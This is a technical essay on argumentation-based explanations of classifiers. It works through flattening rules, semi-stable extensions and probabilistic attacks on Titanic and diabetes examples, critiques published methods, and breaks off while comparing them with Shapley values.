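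Researchers tested the idea on 5,000 simulated images containing bars, circles and rectangles. The outcome depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were associated with the outcome. The researchers trained a neural network on the images, then left circles out of the feature list to imitate an analyst who had overlooked them. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's predictions. It also connected rectangles to the predictions with a double-headed arrow, which indicates a hidden common cause, whereas correlation alone would have made rectangles look like a reason for the predictions.

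This was easier than a real problem because the researchers had designed the answer themselves. On the chest X-rays, they judged the results by whether the selected features seemed medically sensible, though they said they had no expertise in lung physiology. A network can rely on features that aren't medically sensible, so their judgment is weak evidence that the graph describes the network.

For the Titanic, we could also replace the survival column with a classifier's outputs, and the same two steps of FCI and correlation would then at least concern the classifier. But there is a more direct option. The classifier computes its output from the columns we give it, so no hidden factor can influence the output except through those columns. We can change one input, leave the others alone and see whether the output changes. (This is the basis of the tests on the classifier that come later.)

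### The example with one-way links

The rule that outcomes cannot influence features is doubtful for some diseases, but it always holds for a classifier's output, because the classifier receives the features before it produces the output. We can therefore use the rule in our graph without causal discovery. It limits which way a link may point, but doesn't establish whether the classifier uses the feature.

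At the cut-off of 0.17, each feature argument then has one support link and one attack link to the outcomes.

| Feature argument | Supports | Attacks | Weight of each link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | survived | died | 0.54 |
| Male | died | survived | 0.54 |
| First class | survived | died | 0.29 |
| Third class | died | survived | 0.32 |

The attacks between "female" and "male", between "first class" and "third class", and between "survived" and "died" still run both ways with a weight of −1, since neither side has priority. If we count each direction separately, the graph now has 14 links (4 supports and 10 attacks), down from 22.

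"Male" is now the only argument that attacks "female", and "third class" is the only one that attacks "first class". The outcomes no longer attack or support any fact about the passenger.

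## Removing support links and computing the semi-stable extensions

Our graph now has 10 attack links and 4 support links, but the rules that select extensions use only the attacks. The published methods therefore replace the support links with extra attacks, which turns the BAF into an ordinary AF. This is called flattening. The added attacks depend on how support is defined, and in our example that definition determines whether "female" and "third class" can appear in the same extension.

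### Attacks that follow from support

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex work out which attacks follow from the deductive and necessary interpretations of support. Suppose x supports y, and z is a third argument.

Deductive support, under which accepting x commits us to y, gives two kinds of attack.

- Supported attack: if y attacks z, then x attacks z.
- Mediated attack: if z attacks y, then z attacks x.

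In one example, very good marks in every exam support getting a degree with honours, and a single bad mark attacks getting that degree. The bad mark then also attacks "very good marks in every exam", which is a mediated attack.

Necessary support, under which y needs x, gives two different kinds.

- Secondary attack: if z attacks x, then z attacks y.
- Extended attack: if x attacks z, then y attacks z.

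For example, a lamp needs a working electric meter, so a fault in the meter also counts against the lamp lighting up.

"x is necessary for y" means the same as "y deductively supports x", so reversing every support link converts necessary support into deductive support, and vice versa.

Applying these rules once may not produce every attack. Suppose that a supports x, x attacks c, and b supports c. Accepting a rules out c, and therefore b. The first round adds attacks from a to c and from x to b, but we get the attack from a to b only by applying the mediated rule again, this time to the new attack from a to c.

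Evidential support restricts attacks instead of adding them. An argument that has no chain of support from the evidence cannot attack anything.

This reading would suit a classifier quite well, because we could treat the facts about a passenger as the evidence. For our first-class woman, "male" and "third class" would have no support, so their attacks would not count. "Died" would lose both its supporters, and {female, first class, survived} would be the only maximal set left. For a woman in third class, "female" would attack "died" and "third class" would attack "survived", so we would have to reject both outcomes. The published methods instead use flattening, which does not take into account the passenger we are asking about.

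### The three flattening rules

Salgado and colleagues use three rules, where w_AB is the weight of the link from A to B.

| Rule | If | Then | Weight of the new link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support closure | A supports B, and B supports C | A supports C | w_AB × w_BC |
| Support-mediated attack | A supports B, and B attacks C | A attacks C | w_AB × w_BC |
| Defender counter-attack | A attacks B, and C supports B | C attacks A | w_CB |

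They repeat the first rule until it produces nothing new and discard derived links whose weight is below a threshold τ. Despite its name, the second rule is the supported attack described above, not the mediated one.

The first rule assumes that support carries over from one link to the next, but correlations don't always carry over. Suppose we keep every link with a correlation of at least 0.05 and leave the links two-way. "First class" then supports "female" (0.10), and "female" supports "second class" (0.06), because women were slightly over-represented in both classes. The first rule therefore makes "first class" support "second class", although no passenger can be in both.

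Applying the second rule causes a worse problem. "Second class" attacks "first class", so "first class" now attacks itself. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex show that this always happens when an argument supports its own attacker. This self-attack has a weight of only about 0.006, so almost any threshold would remove it, but a chain of stronger correlations could leave a self-attack in the graph.

The second rule is also disputed. Prakken checked whether several abstract frameworks with support fit ASPIC+, a framework that gives arguments an internal structure. Among bipolar frameworks, only versions with direct and secondary attacks fit. He found counterexamples for supported attacks, even when support was deductive.

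### Which way the third rule points

When A attacks B and C supports B, the third rule adds an attack from C to A. Salgado and colleagues justify this by saying that a supporter of B opposes B's attacker. For the same situation, *Support in Abstract Argumentation* (Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, 2010) proposed the mediated attack, which runs in the opposite direction, from A to C.

The direction of the added attack can reverse the result. Suppose we keep only three arguments from the exam example, where "bad mark" attacks "honours" and "very good marks in every exam" supports "honours". With the mediated attack, nothing attacks "bad mark", so we accept it and reject the other two. With the third rule, nothing attacks "very good marks in every exam", so we accept it together with "honours" and reject "bad mark".

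The mediated attack seems more reasonable here. The third rule lets any supporter of a conclusion defeat an objection to it, without giving a reason to doubt the objection. Support for a claim doesn't normally show that the evidence against it is false.

The weight of the new attack is odd too, because it depends only on how strongly C supports B. In our graph, "third class" attacks "survived", and "female" supports "survived" with a weight of 0.54. The third rule therefore makes "female" attack "third class" with a weight of 0.54. The actual correlation between "female" and "third class" is −0.14, which we had dropped as too weak.

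### How many attacks flattening adds

Flattening makes the published graphs much denser.

| Graph | Supports before | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arg-XAI, Titanic | 48 | 131 | 265 |
| Salgado and colleagues, Titanic | 15 | 17 | 57 |
| Salgado and colleagues, diabetes | 13 | 13 | 100 |

Part of the increase in the diabetes graph is probably due to how attacks are counted. The eight attacks between ranges of the same measurement run both ways, so they may count as 16 after the conversion. Splitting the outcome into two arguments adds more attacks. But together these account for less than half of the 87 extra attacks, so most must come from the flattening rules.

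An AF with 18 arguments can have at most 306 attacks between different arguments, and the diabetes graph has about a third of them. To check why an argument is in an extension, a reader has to follow these attacks, most of which do not correspond to any correlation the method measured directly.

### The extensions of the example

When we flatten our six-argument graph, the first rule adds nothing, because the outcomes don't support anything and nothing supports a feature argument. The second rule gives only attacks that we already have. For example, "female" supports "survived" and "survived" attacks "died", so "female" attacks "died" with a weight of 0.54 × 1, the same as the existing attack.

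Before applying the third rule, we therefore still have 10 attacks. They give four semi-stable extensions:

- {female, first class, survived}
- {male, third class, died}
- {female, third class}
- {male, first class}

In the first set, "female" attacks "male" and "died", and "first class" attacks "third class". All the attackers of "survived" are *out*, so "survived" is *in*. The second set works the same way with the roles reversed.

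The last two sets contain no outcome. In {female, third class}, "female" attacks "died" and "third class" attacks "survived", so both outcomes are *out*. Both can be rejected, even though every passenger either survived or died, because an attack in an AF is absolute. We cannot use the graph to weigh the 0.54 from "female" against the 0.32 from "third class" and conclude that survival is more likely.

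The third rule adds four attacks.

| New attack | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Female" on "third class" | 0.54 | "Third class" attacks "survived", which "female" supports |
| "Third class" on "female" | 0.32 | "Female" attacks "died", which "third class" supports |
| "Male" on "first class" | 0.54 | "First class" attacks "died", which "male" supports |
| "First class" on "male" | 0.29 | "Male" attacks "survived", which "first class" supports |

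"Female" now conflicts with "third class", and "male" conflicts with "first class". These conflicts remove the two sets without an outcome and leave only {female, first class, survived} and {male, third class, died}.

Every remaining extension now explains an outcome, but the new attacks are false as claims about the passengers. The 144 women in third class and 122 men in first class together make up 38% of all first- and third-class passengers. Neither extension fits any of them, although a classifier gives an output for each.

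The same thing will happen in larger graphs. If one feature argument favours "survived" and another favours "died", the third rule makes them attack each other, even if they are statistically unrelated. Unless the threshold τ removes these attacks, all features in an extension that link directly to the outcome must favour the same result. In our graph, τ would have to be above 0.54 to bring back the mixed sets.

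For comparison, we can also flatten the graph under the standard readings of support.

| Method | Attacks | Semi-stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| First two rules | 10 | all four |
| All three rules | 14 | the two with an outcome |
| Deductive support | 18 | the two with an outcome |
| Necessary support | 14 | all four |

The third rule's attack runs in the opposite direction to the mediated attack, but the deductive reading gives the same two extensions because whenever a feature that favours survival conflicts with one that favours death, each attacks the other.

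Under the deductive reading, accepting "female" commits us to "survived" and accepting "third class" commits us to "died", so nobody can be both female and in third class. This is wrong because the links only express tendencies, which allow for women in third class.

### The case for semi-stable extensions

Every semi-stable extension in the example is also stable, but the methods use the semi-stable rule instead of the better-known stable rule. Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne give crash resistance and backward compatibility as the two main reasons for the semi-stable rule.

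A formalism is crash resistant if a local fault cannot wipe out the conclusions about everything else, just as one faulty program should not bring down the others in an operating system. In medical diagnosis, for example, a fault in the reasoning about one patient should not affect the conclusions about an unrelated patient. Self-attacking arguments prevent stable semantics from being crash resistant.

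Backward compatibility means keeping the same results for any framework that has stable extensions. Preferred extensions always exist, but switching to them can add new extensions to such a framework, while switching to semi-stable extensions never does.

We can see both advantages by adding a self-attacking argument to Caminada's earlier five-argument graph:

- d and e attack each other.
- d also attacks a.
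- a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a.
- x attacks itself.

Because of x, there is no stable extension, but there are two preferred extensions.

| Preferred extension | Arguments it attacks | Undecided | Semi-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {d, b} | a, c, e | x | yes |
| {e} | d | a, b, c, x | no |

Without x, {d, b} was the only stable extension. The semi-stable rule still picks it and leaves only x undecided.

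Salgado and colleagues choose the semi-stable rule partly because it guarantees an extension for their graphs. They also want explanations that leave as few features undecided as possible, which preferred extensions may not do.

The stable rule can still be useful. As Caminada and co-authors note, when a logic program encodes a set of constraints, getting no answer can correctly show that they have no solution. Here, a self-attack produced by flattening is a fault in the graph. Getting no stable extension would at least prompt someone to look for the fault, whereas the semi-stable rule produces an explanation despite it. A careful implementation could use the semi-stable rule and also report any self-attacking arguments.

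### How often the choice matters

The semi-stable rule can only make a difference if no stable extension exists. Caminada's proof of this is short.

Every stable extension T is semi-stable. T is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it, so it defends its members and is admissible. Its range is the whole set of arguments, so no other range can be larger.

Let S be any semi-stable extension. If its range left out some argument, T would have a larger range, and S would not be semi-stable. So the range of S is also the whole set of arguments. S therefore attacks every argument outside itself, which makes it stable.

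A stable extension always exists if all attacks run both ways and no argument attacks itself. We can build one by starting with the empty set and adding arguments until any further addition would create a conflict. Each argument left out then conflicts with some member of the set. Since attacks run both ways, that member attacks it, so the set is stable.

Outcomes never attack features in our graph, so we can extend the argument to cover the attacks from features to outcomes. We first choose a stable set of features as before, then reject any outcome that this set attacks. If one outcome is left, we add it. If both are left, we add either one, and it attacks the other.

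Using preferred extensions would also give the same result in such a graph. Suppose an admissible set leaves a feature undecided. That feature cannot attack a member of the set, because the set would then have to attack it back, and it would no longer be undecided. We can therefore add the feature to the set, and it defends itself because attacks between features run both ways. Once all the features are decided, we can add an undecided outcome in the same way. A preferred extension cannot be enlarged, so it leaves nothing undecided and is stable.

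All three rules therefore agree on our example, with or without the third flattening rule. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2017) calls a framework "coherent" if every preferred extension is stable. More general conditions for this are still a research topic. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) studies them using the paths in the attack graph.

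The choice of semantics could matter in the published graphs, because the methods for choosing directions can leave one-way attacks between features, and flattening can add more. Salgado and colleagues haven't tested this, but they plan to try other semantics in future work. An easy test would be to compute the stable, preferred and semi-stable extensions of the same graph and compare them. Our example suggests that the choice of flattening rules may matter more than the choice between these semantics.

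### The cost of the computation

Checking that a set is stable is quick, because a program only has to confirm that no member attacks another and that the set attacks every argument outside it. To check that a set is semi-stable, the program may have to rule out every admissible set with a larger range, and there can be a huge number of these.

Complexity theory makes this difference precise. *Paracoherent Answer Set Semantics meets Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) summarises the known results for two questions about an argument.

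| Question | Stable | Semi-stable |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in at least one extension? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it in every extension? | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may take very long. For coNP, the same is true of a counterexample. One level higher, in Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ, even the check can require solving a problem as hard as those in NP.

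These results describe the worst case as graphs grow, but the published graphs are small. A graph with 18 arguments has only 262,144 possible sets, and one with 26 has about 67 million, so a laptop could try them all. A graph with hundreds of arguments would need a better algorithm. The proof above allows a shortcut, which is to look for stable extensions first and do the harder search only if there are none.

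### Treating attacks as probabilities

So far, we have treated an attack with a weight of 0.29 the same as one with a weight of 1. Salgado and colleagues use the weights by taking the constellation approach, in which each attack may or may not be present, and making the probability that it is present proportional to the size of the correlation. Each possible selection of attacks gives a separate AF, called a possible world, with its own extensions.

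If the attacks are independent, the probability of a world is

P(world) = product of p for each attack it includes × product of (1 − p) for each attack it leaves out.

We can try this on our flattened graph by treating each weight as a probability. The six attacks between rival values or outcomes have a weight of 1, so they appear in every world. The other eight attacks can each be present or absent, which gives 2⁸ = 256 worlds.

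The probability of an extension is then the total probability of the worlds in which it is semi-stable. For example, {female, third class, survived} is an extension if "female" and "third class" don't attack each other and "third class" doesn't attack "survived". This has probability (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.32) × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.21. The full results are as follows.

| Features in the extension | With "survived" | With "died" | With no outcome |
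|---|---|---|---|
| Female, first class | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Female, third class | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Male, first class | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Male, third class | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0 |

The probabilities in these rows don't need to add up to 1, because one world can have several extensions. They also aren't the chances that a passenger survived. {female, first class, survived} has a probability of 1 because its members never attack each other and always attack "male", "third class" and "died". This would still be true if sex and ticket class had no correlation with survival, but then {female, first class, died} would also have a probability of 1. The correlations lower the probabilities of the rival sets.

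The probability of an attack is also hard to interpret. A correlation of −0.32 between "third class" and "survived" is not a 32% chance that travelling third class counted against survival. Treating the attacks as independent adds another problem, because "female attacks died" and "male attacks survived" express the same fact about the data, but worlds that include only one of them make up about half of the total probability.

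The number of worlds doubles with every uncertain attack, so Salgado and colleagues compute extensions only for the 50 most likely worlds. In our example, these worlds contain about 48% of the total probability, and the most likely one has only 2%.

In a larger graph, the share can be tiny. If 18 of the 100 attacks in the diabetes graph are certain (those between two ranges of a measurement or between the two outcomes) and each of the 82 uncertain ones has a probability of 0.1, the top 50 worlds would contain less than 1% of the total probability. The most likely world would include none of the 82 attacks, so any combination of measurements could go with either diagnosis.

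If we use correlations as probabilities, the most likely world leaves out every attack with a correlation below 0.5. The 50 most likely worlds are therefore a biased sample that tends to leave out weak attacks. Drawing worlds at random according to their probabilities would avoid this bias. Salgado and colleagues report two representative extensions for each dataset but not their probabilities, so readers cannot tell how much these choices affected the result.

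Bistarelli and colleagues also consider probabilistic attacks and list the computation they require as an open issue. With such attacks, even the grounded extension is intractable to compute. They suggest restricting the graphs to polytrees, which have no loops even if we ignore the direction of the links. This would make the problem tractable, but it would exclude every graph that follows the fixed rule about rival values, because two values that attack each other form a loop.

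In *Conditional Probabilistic Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues let the probability of one link depend on whether another is present. This could solve the problem of two attacks that express the same fact, but they take the probabilities as given and don't address how to derive them from data.

Computing the exact probability that an argument is accepted in their framework is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. They give a faster approximation with a bounded error, but it applies only to graphs where no cycle contains an odd number of attacks. The full Titanic data break this condition because "first class", "second class" and "third class" all attack each other, which makes a cycle of three attacks.

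### Extensions without flattening

Alfano and colleagues also define extensions directly on a BAF with necessary support, which avoids the extra attacks. A set of arguments defeats an argument if it attacks that argument or defeats one of its supporters. An argument is acceptable if the set defeats all its attackers and all its supporters are acceptable too. Arguments that depend on a cycle of support count as defeated, so two arguments cannot be accepted only because they support each other.

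Their definitions cover grounded, complete, preferred and stable extensions. *On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) also covers semi-stable extensions, which it defines as preferred extensions whose accepted and defeated arguments together form a maximal set. Someone could therefore keep the semi-stable rule and drop the flattening step.

On our graph, the direct definition for necessary support gives the same four extensions as flattening. Reversing the support links gives the deductive reading, under which only the two extensions with an outcome remain. Working directly on the BAF makes the result easier to trace, but we still have to choose a meaning for support.

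*Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (Müller, Vesic and Yun, 2026) describes two strengths of support. The paper deals with arguments that have premises and conclusions, but the idea also applies here. Under strong coherence, anyone who accepts enough support for an argument must also accept the argument, unless they accept a specific reason why its inference fails. Under weak coherence, they must accept the argument only if they can also defend it.

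In one of their examples, a newspaper quotes Clara as saying Anne-Sophie owns a violin, while Diego says Hilary owns it. Weak coherence lets us accept that Clara made the claim without deciding whether it is true.

Under weak coherence, we can accept {female, third class} in our passenger graph without accepting an outcome. Being female supports survival, but the set cannot defend "survived" against "third class", so we don't have to accept "survived". Strong coherence rules the set out because it would make us accept both outcomes, which conflict.

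Potyka and colleagues also work without flattening in their bi-stable labellings of random forests, where support is a direct counterpart of attack.

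## Reading an extension as reasons for one prediction

An extension only lists arguments, however we compute it. A reader who sees only {female, first class, survived} cannot tell how the first two arguments affect the third. Fan and Toni (2015), in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, point out that the usual semantics identify acceptable arguments without giving concrete justifications for them. To get a justification, we have to go back to the links between the arguments.

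### From a list to sentences

According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a common approach is to follow part of the graph and show which arguments attack or defend a given argument. Arg-XAI's last step does this and produces an explanation tree, which we can build as follows.

1. Choose an extension that contains the predicted class, and put the class at the root.
2. Add a branch for each member that supports the class.
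3. Add a branch for each argument that attacks the class.
4. Under each attacker, put the members of the extension that defeat it.
5. Write one sentence for each branch.

For our first-class woman, the tree has five branches.

| Branch | Link to "survived" | Defeated by | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | support | | She was a woman, and women survived more often than men. |
| First class | support | | She travelled first class, and first-class passengers survived more often than others. |
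| Male | attack | female | Being male would count against survival, but she was a woman. |
| Third class | attack | first class | A third-class ticket would count against survival, but hers was first class. |
| Died | attack | female, first class, survived | Her sex and her ticket both count against the rival outcome. |

The last three sentences add little to the first two here, so a short version could leave them out.

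Step 2 needs to take its links from the original BAF, which still has the support links. Step 4 should use the original BAF too. Otherwise, because of the third flattening rule, the tree would show "third class" as rejected on the ground that the passenger was a woman.

A dispute tree is a more formal version, in which a proponent and an opponent take turns. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, such trees often come with guarantees that an explanation exists, that it establishes whether we can accept the argument, and that everything in it is relevant. These guarantees apply to the graph, so if a link misrepresents the classifier, a correct tree will contain the same error.

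### The published Titanic and diabetes readings

Salgado and colleagues print two extensions for the Titanic data, one with each outcome.

| Feature | Extension with "died" | Extension with "survived" |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | male | female |
| Ticket class | third | first |
| Fare | under 7.133 | 10.481 to 74.375 |
| Age | under 6.5 | under 6.5 |
| Port | Cherbourg | Cherbourg |
| Siblings or spouse aboard | yes | yes |
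| Parents or children aboard | yes | yes |

Salgado and colleagues read the first extension as a man who travelled third class on a low fare. Being male is a strong argument against survival, and third class adds to the case against it through the low fare. Their reading of the second extension is the opposite. Under the heading "dialectical contrast", they then present the two readings as coherent stories that cannot both be true.

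These readings use only the first three of the table's seven rows. They also attribute women's higher survival to the policy of "women and children first", an explanation that no argument in the graph expresses. It is reasonable background knowledge, but it didn't come from the method. R Documentation's *Titanic* notes that the policy was not entirely successful in saving the women and children in third class.

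The diabetes extensions have the same structure.

| Measurement | Extension with diabetes | Extension without diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 127.5 or more | under 127.5 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 27.85 or more | under 27.85 |
| Insulin | 121 or more | under 121 |
| Age | 28.5 or more | under 28.5 |
| Pregnancies | 7 or more | 6 or fewer |
| Skin thickness | 31.5 or more | under 31.5 |
| Family history score | 0.528 or more | under 0.528 |
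| Blood pressure | under 69 | under 69 |

In this reading, the features reinforce each other. For example, older age and more pregnancies go with a higher BMI, and thicker skin goes with higher insulin. The opposite extension describes a low-risk patient. Salgado and colleagues write that each feature in the first extension has a conflicting counterpart in the second, but this is true of only seven of the eight. The exception is blood pressure, which both readings leave out.

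The wording also makes the profiles sound more clinical than they are. "Older age" starts at 29, "multiple pregnancies" means at least seven, and a "healthy BMI" is anything under 27.85, although doctors usually count 25 and above as overweight. A woman with three children could easily think "multiple pregnancies" described her. Giving the ranges in the sentence avoids this.

According to the reading of the second extension, the low-risk patient also has "no features arguing in favor of a diabetes diagnosis". This is weak evidence about the patient because the method almost guarantees it. Flattening makes any argument that supports diabetes attack "no diabetes".

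### Members that cannot be reasons

"Age under 6.5" appears in both Titanic extensions, so it cannot explain why one has "survived" and the other has "died". The same is true of Cherbourg, the two kinds of relatives, and blood pressure in the diabetes pair. In the passenger list on Hugging Face, 33 of the 47 children under 6.5 survived. Being that young favoured survival, but it is also in the extension for "died".

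The semi-stable rule helps to produce such members, because every semi-stable extension contains every unattacked argument, even one with no links at all. Suppose that a semi-stable extension S does not contain an unattacked argument x. No member of S attacks x, and x cannot attack a member of S, because S would then have to attack x back. Adding x to S would therefore give an admissible set with a larger range, which contradicts the assumption that S is semi-stable.

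This may be how arguments about relatives came to be included in the extensions. Each kind of relative has only one argument in the published extensions, with no visible competing argument such as "no siblings", and Salgado and colleagues describe the effects of these features as weak and localised.

Age does have a rival value. If we add "under 6.5" and "6.5 or over" to our six-argument graph and let them attack only each other, each extension comes in two versions, one for each age range. Nothing in the graph favours either version, so printing only one is an arbitrary choice. The published pair could have arisen this way, since the possible worlds that Salgado and colleagues sample leave out many attacks.

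*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) excludes an extension's irrelevant arguments from the explanation. An argument is relevant if it attacks or defends the conclusion, directly or through other arguments. In an example adapted from software that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent webshops, one extension contains eight arguments, including the conclusion that a certain shop is fraudulent. The explanation consists of the only two that defend this conclusion, namely that the complaint about the shop cannot be retracted and that its web address is not registered with the chamber of commerce.

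Borg and Bex also observe that people who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?". They answer the second question with the arguments that appear in both of two sets, the arguments that defend P and the arguments against Q that the extension leaves unanswered. For our passenger, P is "survived" and Q is "died". Both sets contain "female", "first class" and "survived". "Survived" doesn't explain itself, so the reasons are "female" and "first class". Two age ranges that attack only each other would be in neither set.

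The arguments in the webshop example are all about one particular shop. Ours are about passengers in general, so we need a further check that each argument is true of the person. This gives a working rule. Report a member of the extension only if

1. it holds for the record we are explaining,
2. it has a link to the predicted class, directly or through other members, and
3. the opposing extension has a different value of the same feature.

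For a 30-year-old woman in first class with a fare of £50, the rule keeps sex, ticket class and fare, and removes the other four features. If she had paid £80, the rule would also remove the fare.

However, the rule can hide evidence against the prediction. Suppose a classifier labels a patient with a glucose reading of 150 and a BMI of 26 as diabetic. The rule keeps glucose but drops BMI, because "27.85 or more" is false for her. Her BMI range belongs to the opposing extension, so it is evidence against the diagnosis. A fair explanation would list it separately under "counts against".

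Checking condition 2 also requires the graph, not just the extension. Salgado and colleagues describe the diabetes graph as having a direct link from glucose to the outcome, support from insulin and BMI, and paths from skin thickness, pregnancies and age to these. They do not mention a path from family history, although their reading includes family history. Someone applying the rule would have to look for that path before repeating the claim.

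### Profiles of a class

We need condition 1 because the methods compute extensions without using the record of the person in question. Each extension is a profile of a class, such as "survivors", and may not resemble a given member of that class.

In their slides on Arg-XAI, Bistarelli and colleagues ask why a passenger called Anna survived. Their extension for survival contains female, first class, a fare of at least 10.4812, age under 0.96, Cherbourg, one parent or child aboard, and one sibling or spouse. The passenger list has several survivors called Anna, and the extension is the same for all of them. Anna Ward was 35 and travelled first class without relatives, while Anna Turja was 18 and travelled third class. The Arg-XAI paper also uses this extension for a passenger aged 24, even though it contains age under 0.96.

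Without a filter, such profiles can also become long. The extension that Bistarelli and colleagues show for heart attacks has 13 feature values, and a tree with a sentence for each value would be tiring to read.

No passenger on the 891-person list fits either of the full extensions from Salgado and colleagues, and the nearest cases count against them. The only girl under 6.5 in first class was Loraine Allison, aged 2, who died. The only boy recorded as under 6.5 who boarded at Cherbourg with a third-class ticket was Assad Thomas, aged about five months, who survived.

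The profiles do better if we keep only the three features that differ.

| Profile | Passengers who fit | Had the outcome in the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Female, first class, fare 10.481 to 74.375 | 32 | 31 survived |
| Male, third class, fare under 7.133 | 29 | 27 died |

These are accurate but cover only 61 people. Even among first-class women, about two thirds paid fares above the range. Dropping the fare gives the two extensions of our worked example, which fit 94 women and 347 men. Of these, 91 women survived and 300 men died.

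The two profiles together fit 441 of the 891 passengers. 89% of these passengers had the expected outcome, and their fates were the easiest to predict. The other 450 include everyone in second class and everyone whose sex and ticket class are associated with opposite outcomes. Explanations would be most useful for these 450, because a classifier's output is hardest to guess for them.

### The third-class woman

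Half of the 144 women in third class survived. For example, Laina Heikkinen, aged 26, and Matilda Petranec, aged 28, both travelled alone in third class from Southampton, on fares of 7.925 and 7.8958 respectively. Heikkinen survived and Petranec died.

Neither extension of our worked example fits a woman in third class, because one contains "first class" and the other contains "male". Whatever the classifier predicts for her, we have no extension to put at the start of the tree.

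An obvious remedy is to delete every feature argument that is false of her before computing anything. This leaves "female", "third class", "survived" and "died". Each feature keeps only one value, so little computation is needed. Seven features and two outcomes make nine arguments, which form only 512 possible sets.

This works well for the first-class woman, giving {female, first class, survived} as the only extension. It would also automatically remove "age under 6.5" from her explanation. For the third-class woman, the result depends on the flattening rules.

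- With the first two rules, the only extension is {female, third class}, which still has no outcome.
- With all three rules, there are two extensions, {female, survived} and {third class, died}. Each has an outcome, but each rejects a fact about her that we know to be true.

We could forbid attacks on known facts, but then we would get {female, third class} again. Fixing the values also removes the opposing profile. To explain why she got this output rather than the other one, we would need to choose a second record, such as a woman in first class, and compute its extension too.

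We could also follow the stronger link. The support from "female" (0.54) outweighs the attack from "third class" (0.32), so we would accept "survived" for all 144 women, 72 of whom actually survived. But this makes the graph a second classifier, built from correlations, and nothing ensures that it agrees with the one we want to explain. If that classifier outputs "died" for one of these women, we would still accept "survived".

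We could also use more specific arguments, such as "woman in third class". Including the port in such arguments looks promising, because the counts in notebook.community's *pandas crosstab* differ a lot between ports.

| Women in third class who boarded at | Passengers | Survived | Correlation with "survived" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherbourg | 23 | 15 (65%) | 0.09 |
| Queenstown | 33 | 24 (73%) | 0.14 |
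| Southampton | 88 | 33 (38%) | −0.01 |
| All three | 144 | 72 (50%) | 0.10 |

None of these correlations reaches our cut-off of 0.17, so all four arguments would lose their links to the outcome. The correlations are low partly because small groups tend to correlate weakly with the outcome, even when their survival rate is unusual. We could lower the cut-off, but the graph would grow quickly. Sex, ticket class and port alone have 18 combinations, and a reader would have to find the right one.

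I think the remedy least likely to mislead readers is to stop looking for an extension, take the classifier's output as given, and list the graph's arguments for and against it. If the output for Heikkinen is "survived", we would write that being a woman counts in favour of survival, that a third-class ticket counts against it, and that the graph does not show which matters more. We lose the guarantee of coherence, because the set {female, third class, survived} contains an internal attack, and we correctly admit that we haven't explained the output.

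### What membership in an extension means

Even when an extension fits the person, it supports only the claim that its arguments can be defended together. Readers of "she survived because she was a woman in first class" will probably take it to mean more than that.

Being female and travelling in first class did not guarantee survival, since three of the 94 women in first class died. Survival didn't require both, since 72 women in third class and 45 men in first class survived. The correlation with survival is also almost twice as large for sex as for class. Readers may still take the two facts to be sufficient or necessary for survival, or think they matter equally because the extension lists them side by side.

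In *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, Borg and Bex (2020) treat it as a separate question which arguments are necessary, or sufficient, to accept a given argument. It has to be separate because the extension doesn't show the answer. In our graph, the extension is {female, first class, survived} whether we use the first two flattening rules or all three. With the first two, we can accept "survived" only if we accept both "female" and "first class", because each defeats an attacker that the other cannot. With all three, either one is enough.

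The answers would also describe the graph rather than the classifier. If a classifier uses only sex, her ticket has no effect on its prediction, whichever flattening rules we choose.

Salgado and colleagues set a higher standard in their introduction, where they write that satisfactory answers identify the features that would alter the outcome if they changed. An extension is not evidence of this, because computing it doesn't involve changing any of the passenger's features. The evidence does support saying that being a woman and travelling first class are both associated with survival in the passenger data. Saying that the classifier predicted survival because of these features would require a test on the classifier.

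## Running SHAP, LIME and a pruned decision tree on the same case

SHAP and LIME both run the classifier on many altered inputs, which the frameworks built from data never do. A decision tree doesn't need these queries because we can read its tests directly. We can compare all three with the argument graph on the case that the graph handled worst, a woman in third class.

Our classifier is a toy model that takes only sex and ticket class as input and outputs the share of passengers with that combination who survived. AnalyticsDojo's *Introduction to Python* gives the counts.

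| | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 91 of 94 (0.968) | 70 of 76 (0.921) | 72 of 144 (0.500) |
| Men | 45 of 122 (0.369) | 17 of 108 (0.157) | 47 of 347 (0.135) |

The model outputs 0.5 for a woman in third class and averages 0.384 over all 891 passengers. The table is the whole model, so we can check every explanation against it. The model also matches the data exactly, which makes it the most favourable case for a graph built from the data.

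### Dividing the output with Shapley values

In game theory, Shapley values divide a sum of money among the players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the prediction as the sum.

Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. We start by knowing nothing, reveal the features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output. The change can depend on the order, so we average over all possible orders. For M features, this gives feature i the value

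φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can be added in only two orders. w3resource's *Pandas Pivot Titanic* gives the four average survival rates we need: 0.384 for everyone, 0.742 for women, 0.242 for third class and 0.5 for women in third class.

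| Order | Change from sex | Change from ticket class |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | +0.358 | −0.242 |
| Ticket class first | +0.258 | −0.141 |
| Average | +0.308 | −0.192 |

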